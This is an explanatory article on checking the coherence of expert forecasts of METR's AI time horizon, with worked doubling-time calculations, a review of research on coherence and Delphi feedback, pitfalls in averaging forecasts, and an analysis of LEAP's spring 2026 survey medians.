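An expert's answers are coherent if they are mathematically consistent with each other. A starting level and a constant doubling time determine every later level and the date the quantity passes any threshold, so an expert who gives a doubling time, a level and a date can contradict themselves. Organisers can check for coherence immediately, long before they learn whether the forecast is right, and can ask the expert about any mismatch while they still remember their reasoning.

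### The procedure

The organisers first fix the baseline, the present level from which every expert projects growth. For a time horizon, they state its value, the date, the success rate and the task set. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) covers the statistical correction mentioned earlier. An expert who remembered a figure from before the correction could seem to contradict themselves by up to a third of a doubling without making any mistake.

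The question should also say whether a model counts from its release or only once METR has published a result. METR warns that it skips some releases and that its measurements can take a long time to appear. The Manifold prediction market question *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* counted models released by 31 August 2026 and allowed two more months for METR to measure them.

Each expert then gives a level for a future date and, separately, an average doubling time up to that date. Asking for the level first is better, because an expert who has just written down a doubling time may calculate the level from it. The two answers would then agree but reveal nothing about the expert's intuition.

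The organisers convert both answers into doublings and subtract:

gap = t/T − log2(L/L0)

Here t is the length of the forecast, T the stated doubling time, L the stated level and L0 the baseline. A positive gap means the stated level is lower than the doubling time implies, as expected from someone who fails to compound.

Finally, the organisers show the expert what each answer implies about the other and ask which one to revise and why. They shouldn't suggest which answer is wrong, because they don't know. They should also keep the original answers.

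The Manifold question gave its forecasters similar help in advance by listing the doubling times since GPT-5 that different time horizons would imply: about 9 months for a horizon of 6 hours, 7 months for 8 hours, and 5.3 months for 12 hours. Traders at one point gave a 30% chance to a result below 8 hours, which readers could convert directly into a 30% chance of growth slower than one doubling every 7 months. Showing the conversions in advance saves a round of questions, but the organisers then can't find out what people would have answered without them, and the listed doubling times may act as anchors.

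### A worked case

Suppose the baseline is 5 hours. An expert predicts 40 hours in two years and later gives an average doubling time of 6 months for the same period. Two years contain four 6-month periods, so the doubling time implies 5 × 2⁴, or 80 hours. The predicted 40 hours is only three doublings above the baseline, so the two answers differ by 24/6 − log₂(40/5) = 1 doubling.

The form could then show this message:

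> You expect the time horizon to double every 6 months, on average, over the next two years. At that rate, it would grow from 5 hours to 80 hours. You also expect it to be 40 hours in two years, which would mean a doubling every 8 months. Would you like to change the doubling time, the level, both or neither, and why?

An answer of 40 hours is close to what Levy and Tasoff's model predicts for a typical person who accepts the 6-month doubling time. With their median accuracy of 0.6 and four periods of 100% growth, the model gives 5 × (1.6⁴ + 0.4 × 4), or 41 hours. A straight-line projection would give 25 hours and a gap of 1.7 doublings. The expert might have reached 40 hours in several other ways, though, so the size of the gap doesn't prove what caused it.

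Small gaps are not worth raising with the expert. An expert who rounds to the nearest month may write "6 months" for any doubling time between 5.5 and 6.5 months, which can change a two-year forecast by up to 0.4 doublings. Experts may also round levels, for example by writing 100 hours instead of 80. A cut-off of half a doubling would ignore most of these gaps over two years, but longer forecasts need a higher cut-off because the effect of rounding the doubling time grows with the length of the forecast.

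A date can help locate the problem. If the same expert expects the time horizon to reach 160 hours in 30 months, the date agrees with the 6-month doubling time, since five doublings would take 30 months. The level then disagrees with both. If the expert says 40 months, the date agrees with the level instead. The mismatch suggests which of the three answers the expert should recheck, though the two that match could still be wrong.

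### Checking the ranges

Ranges can disagree even when the central answers match. Suppose another expert starts from the same 5 hours and gives a central doubling time of 6 months, with a 10% chance that it will be below 4 months and a 10% chance that it will be above 12.

| Average doubling time | Doublings in two years | Level after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 | 320 hours |
| 6 months | 4 | 80 hours |
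| 12 months | 2 | 20 hours |

The range of levels should therefore run from 20 to 320 hours, with the shortest doubling time, 4 months, giving the highest level. The central level of 80 hours is two doublings from each end, even though 6 months is not midway between 4 and 12.

When asked for levels, the expert may give a much narrower range, say 50 to 120 hours, which is only about 1.3 doublings wide. That range implies doubling times between 5.2 and 7.2 months, so the expert has given less than a 10% chance to either of METR's January estimates for the period since 2024, which were 89 and 109 days. An expert who sees this may decide that the range of levels was too narrow, or that the range of doubling times was too wide because a level of 320 hours seems absurd. Either revision is legitimate if the expert can defend it, but without the feedback the expert would not know there was a choice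 to make.

Each end of the range converts exactly because the question asks for one average doubling time over the whole period. If an expert gives a 10% chance that the average doubling time is below 4 months, that implies a 10% chance that the final level is above 320 hours.

### Finding out why answers disagree

An expert who leaves both answers unchanged may have a good reason. In the worked case, capability that doubled every 6 months in the first year and every 12 months in the second would reach 40 hours. The expert's only mistake would be giving the first year's doubling time of 6 months when the question asked for the average over both years, which is 8 months.

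To tell this expert apart from one who failed to compound, the organisers can ask a question with a correct answer: "If the time horizon did double every 6 months for two years, what would it be?" An expert who says 80 hours can compound, so the gap must have another cause, while one who says 40 hours has made an arithmetic error, whatever they believe about AI. The organisers can then ask for a doubling time for each year to see whether the expert expects a slowdown. They should ask the arithmetic question first, because an expert who has just discovered a mismatch could be tempted to invent a slowdown to explain it.

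A wrong baseline can produce the same numbers as exponential growth bias. An expert who thought the current time horizon was 2.5 hours, half the true figure, would have reached 40 hours by compounding correctly. An expert who distrusts METR's human completion times may start from a lower figure without saying so. That expert should be asked to forecast METR's number rather than the "true" one.

The expert may also have had different tasks in mind for the two questions. Someone asked what AI "will be able to do" in two years may think of work that requires judgment instead of METR's software tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing new AI tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Nobody can convert progress of this kind into doublings in hours, so a level based on it can't be checked against a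 doubling time.

| Cause of the gap | Level if the pace stays at 6 months | Answer the expert should revise |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to compound | Expert says 40 hours | The level, to 80 hours |
| Expected slowdown in year two | Expert says 80 hours | The average doubling time, to 8 months |
| Baseline of 2.5 hours | Expert says 40 hours, until told the baseline | The level, to 80 hours |
| Different tasks in mind | Expert says 80 hours | Whichever answer was about the wrong tasks |

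The arithmetic question has to repeat the baseline. Otherwise, as the table shows, an expert who starts from 2.5 hours looks just like one who can't calculate compound growth.

A gap in doublings also doesn't measure how much harder the tasks become. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with task length below 30 minutes, so a one-doubling gap in a forecast of today's best systems may reflect a larger disagreement about ability than the same gap would have at the time of GPT-4.

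### Whether coherence and feedback improve accuracy

A forecaster's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong, as Cotra's were in January 2026. An expert in the worked case could also make the answers agree by changing the correct one. If the time horizon doubles every 6 months, an expert who revises the doubling time to 8 months ends up with two wrong answers instead of one.

There is nevertheless a mathematical reason to expect some benefit. Let x and y be the numbers of doublings implied by the expert's doubling time and level, m the midpoint between them, and d the number of doublings that actually happen. Then

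(x − d)² + (y − d)² = 2(m − d)² + (x − y)²/2

The left side is the total squared error of the two original answers, and 2(m − d)² is the total after replacing both with the midpoint. The remaining term is never negative, so using the midpoint never increases the total error and reduces it whenever the answers disagree. In the worked case, x is 4, y is 3 and m is 3.5. If the time horizon doubles four times, the total squared error falls from 1 to 0.5. The answer derived from the doubling time gets worse, but the level answer improves by more.

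The argument for taking the midpoint of an expert's two answers is strongest when the errors in both are random. Exponential growth bias pushes levels down, so the midpoint between the level implied by a correct rate and an uncompounded level keeps half of the error. If the organisers have established that an expert failed to compound, they should let the expert recalculate the level instead of using the midpoint.

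Most research on coherence deals with probabilities, which must obey rules such as adding up to 100% across all possible outcomes. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski, Olson and colleagues asked forecasters for additional, logically related probabilities. They adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent and gave more weight to people whose original answers had been more coherent. The combined forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than a simple average. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami made each analyst's probability judgments coherent and then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. Part of that improvement came from the averaging.

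In both cases, the researchers changed the numbers themselves and didn't ask the forecasters to reconsider. The best evidence in this field on the effect of reconsidering is the calculator experiment with German business students. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, then to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons, and estimate again. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy more than averaging two estimates made without that instruction. This is a reason to ask experts to explain a mismatch instead of merely correcting it.

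Researchers have studied feedback from other experts more thoroughly than coherence checks. In the Delphi method, experts see a summary of the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own over several rounds. Rowe and Wright's review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found that the method beat simple averages of separate judgments in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. A coherence check instead shows experts what their own answers imply. The two kinds of feedback should probably come in separate rounds, since an expert who sees both at once may remove a contradiction by copying the group.

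None of these studies tested the effect of telling people that their growth rate and level contradict each other. The case for doing so therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic and on how little effort the procedure takes. Even if experts' final forecasts were no more accurate, their answers would be easier to interpret.

### Combining several experts

Organisers can create a contradiction by averaging experts' answers, even if each expert's answers are consistent. Suppose the time horizon is currently 5 hours, and one expert expects it to double every 3 months while another expects it to double every 12 months. The first expects a horizon of 80 hours after a year, and the second expects 10 hours.

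| What the organisers average | Average | Growth in a year | 5 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling times (3 and 12 months) | 7.5 months | 3x | 15 hours |
| Doublings per year (4 and 1) | 2.5 | 5.7x | 28 hours |
| Levels (80 and 10 hours) | 45 hours | 9x | 45 hours |

The results differ by up to 1.6 doublings, more than the gap in the worked case. Averaging the doubling times gives the lowest forecast because a doubling time is the reciprocal of a growth rate, so the slow expert's 12 months counts for more than the fast expert's 3. Averaging the levels gives the highest forecast because the fast expert's level makes up most of the average, and its share grows over time. After two years the two experts expect 1,280 and 20 hours, and the average of 650 hours implies a doubling time of 3.4 months, compared with 3.8 months after one year. The averaged forecast therefore seems to show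 an acceleration that neither expert expects.

Averaging dates has the opposite effect. One expert expects the time horizon to reach 160 hours after 15 months, and the other after 60. The average is 37.5 months, which is also how long five doublings take at the average doubling time of 7.5 months. But the average of their levels passes 160 hours in less than 18 months. If a survey published both average levels and average dates, the two would appear to disagree by more than a year and a half.

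Averaging doublings per year avoids this problem. It gives the same result as taking the geometric mean of the levels, √(80 × 10), or 28 hours. The implied doubling time is 4.8 months however far ahead the organisers look. This method also treats forecasts of twice and half the central level as equally far from it. The arithmetic mean of the levels is appropriate only when someone needs the expected value in hours, for instance because costs rise in proportion to it.

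Medians cause less trouble. If a third expert gives a doubling time of 6 months, that is the median doubling time, and the same expert's two doublings a year, level of 20 hours after a year, and 30 months to reach 160 hours are also the medians. Converting between measures either keeps the experts in the same order or reverses it, so the same person stays in the middle, provided that all the experts start from the same baseline and expect a constant pace.

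With an even number of experts, the usual median is the average of the two middle answers, so the choice of measure matters again. The effect is small if those answers are close. For middle answers of 5 and 6 months, the level after a year is 22.7 hours if the organisers average the doubling times and 23.2 hours if they average the levels. The effect is larger in a panel of two with doubling times of 3 and 12 months, because the median is then the average of two distant answers. The organisers can avoid the problem by converting the two middle answers to doublings and averaging those.

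The 10th percentile of a panel's doubling times corresponds to the 90th percentile of its levels, so a check should match the percentiles in reverse order. A median alone doesn't show how much the experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper on LEAP, attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty.

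### The LEAP forecasts of spring 2026

LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked panelists to predict the longest value of METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026. It also asked them to predict the year in which an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert 8 hours or more. Readers can use the published medians and the baseline of 1.5 hours to check roughly whether the two predictions agree.

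The experts' median of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 implies a doubling about every 7 months. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 50% probability to reaching 8 hours in "2030 or earlier". That is 44 months after the survey opened if it means the beginning of 2030, or 56 months if it means the end. Going from 1.5 to 8 hours takes 2.4 doublings, so the implied doubling time is 18 to 23 months. The table gives the same calculation for the superforecasters and the public.

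| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Median date for 8 hours | Implied doubling time from April 2026 | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 18 to 23 months | 29 to 39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 8 to 13 months | 10 to 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 53 to 58 months | 85 to 93 months |

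The last column shows the mismatch more clearly because its dates depend on growth over the whole period, including the fast growth predicted for 2026. If the expert medians were one person's forecast, the time horizon would double every 7 months until December and then take at least four times as long to double again. The three groups' medians for 2026 are within 0.2 doublings of each other, but their dates for reaching a time horizon of 8 hours differ by up to nine years.

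Exponential growth bias is a likely cause, but it can't explain all of this. The next table shows when each group would expect 8 hours if it extended its own 2026 forecast, either at a constant doubling time or in a straight line.

| Group | 8 hours at a constant doubling time | 8 hours on a straight line | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | September 2027 | September 2028 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | September 2027 | July 2028 | 2028 |
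| Public | December 2027 | April 2029 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' date matches a straight-line projection, although a moderate slowdown would fit just as well. The experts' date is more than a year later than that projection, and the public's is almost eight years later. Even someone who ignored compounding completely would have given an earlier date than the median expert, so something else must have made the expert's date later.

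### What else could explain the gap

The institute's summary paraphrases the questions, so anyone repeating this calculation should first check the wording in the full details it refers to. If the date question concerned tasks of "8 hours or more", it required more than an 80% time horizon of 8 hours, since success is rarer on longer tasks. On the logistic curve used earlier, with a slope of 0.6, a system would need an 80% time horizon of about 16 hours to average 80% on tasks spread between 8 and 30 hours. This adds one doubling and reduces the experts' implied doubling time from 18–23 months to 13–17 months.

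The phrase "software tasks" could make a larger difference. Some experts may have predicted METR's benchmark for 2026 but thought of ordinary software work when they chose a year. If an expert assumed Naam's five-doubling gap for OpenAI's internal work, AI would need 7.5 doublings instead of 2.4 to handle 8-hour tasks at work. Over 44 to 56 months, that is one doubling every 6 to 8 months, almost exactly the pace that the expert median implies for 2026. This explanation is speculative because Naam's comparison appeared half a year after the survey, but many AI experts would have known from experience that their own work was messier than a benchmark.

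Doubts about measurement could also have led panelists to forecast a later date. The 50% horizon is roughly five times the 80% horizon, so 8 hours at 80% success corresponds to about 40 hours at 50%, far more than METR's task set could reliably measure at the time. A panelist who thought only a published METR result would count may have added time for METR to build a harder test.

The simplest coherent explanation is still that respondents expected a slowdown, and the previous section gave several reasons for one. But the slowdown would have to be severe and start almost immediately, and experts who expected that should be able to name its cause. Other respondents may have picked a year that felt about right, especially members of the public, many of whom had probably never seen METR's graph before answering.

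The medians may also belong to different people. Imagine a panel of three experts:

| Expert | Level at the end of 2026 | Date for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 hours | 2028 |
| B | 3.4 hours | 2034 |
| C | 5 hours | 2030 |

The medians are 3.4 hours and 2030, but no expert gave both answers. This can happen only if at least some experts either expect the pace to change or contradict themselves. If each expert had applied a constant doubling time to the same baseline, the same expert would have given the median answer to both questions, and the two medians would have been consistent.

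The institute could settle much of this with data it already has, because it links each panelist's answers across surveys. For example, it found that 74% of participants had stayed within one point of their forecast from nine months earlier on a ten-level scale of AI's impact on society. Linking each panelist's level and date in the same way would show how many gave answers consistent with a constant pace, how many implied a slowdown, and how many gave dates later than a straight line would imply. The last group's written reasons would be the most interesting.

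Another question from the same survey shows how a date can mislead readers who overlook its condition. The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The unconditional probability is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050 and about 60% by 2065, so it passes 50% between those years. These figures are approximate because they multiply two medians, a problem that the three imaginary experts illustrate. A coherence check on dates also has to account for the probability that the event never happens.

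### Results since the survey

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This was one doubling above the baseline, already higher than the public's median forecast for the end of the year, and only 0.1 doublings below the experts' median forecast.

The result changes what an answer of 3.4 hours means. On 20 April it implied a doubling every 7 months, but from an expert who knew the new figure it would have implied almost five years until the next doubling. The institute should therefore analyse answers from before and after 8 May separately, or at least record what each panelist knew.

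The experts' median for 2026 now looks much too low. In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, the best models' time horizon reached about a working week, though Faisal's report doesn't give the success rate. If this is the usual 50% time horizon and the fivefold ratio still holds, the 80% time horizon was already about 8 hours. That is 1.2 doublings above the experts' median for the end of 2026 and equal to the threshold they had expected to be reached in 2030. Naam's projection for the beginning of September is higher still, at 26.7 hours with 80% success. However, Naam's projection is based on capability index scores, not direct measurement, and the November update used longer tasks than the ones panelists had seen, so neither figure is an exact test of the LEAP forecasts.
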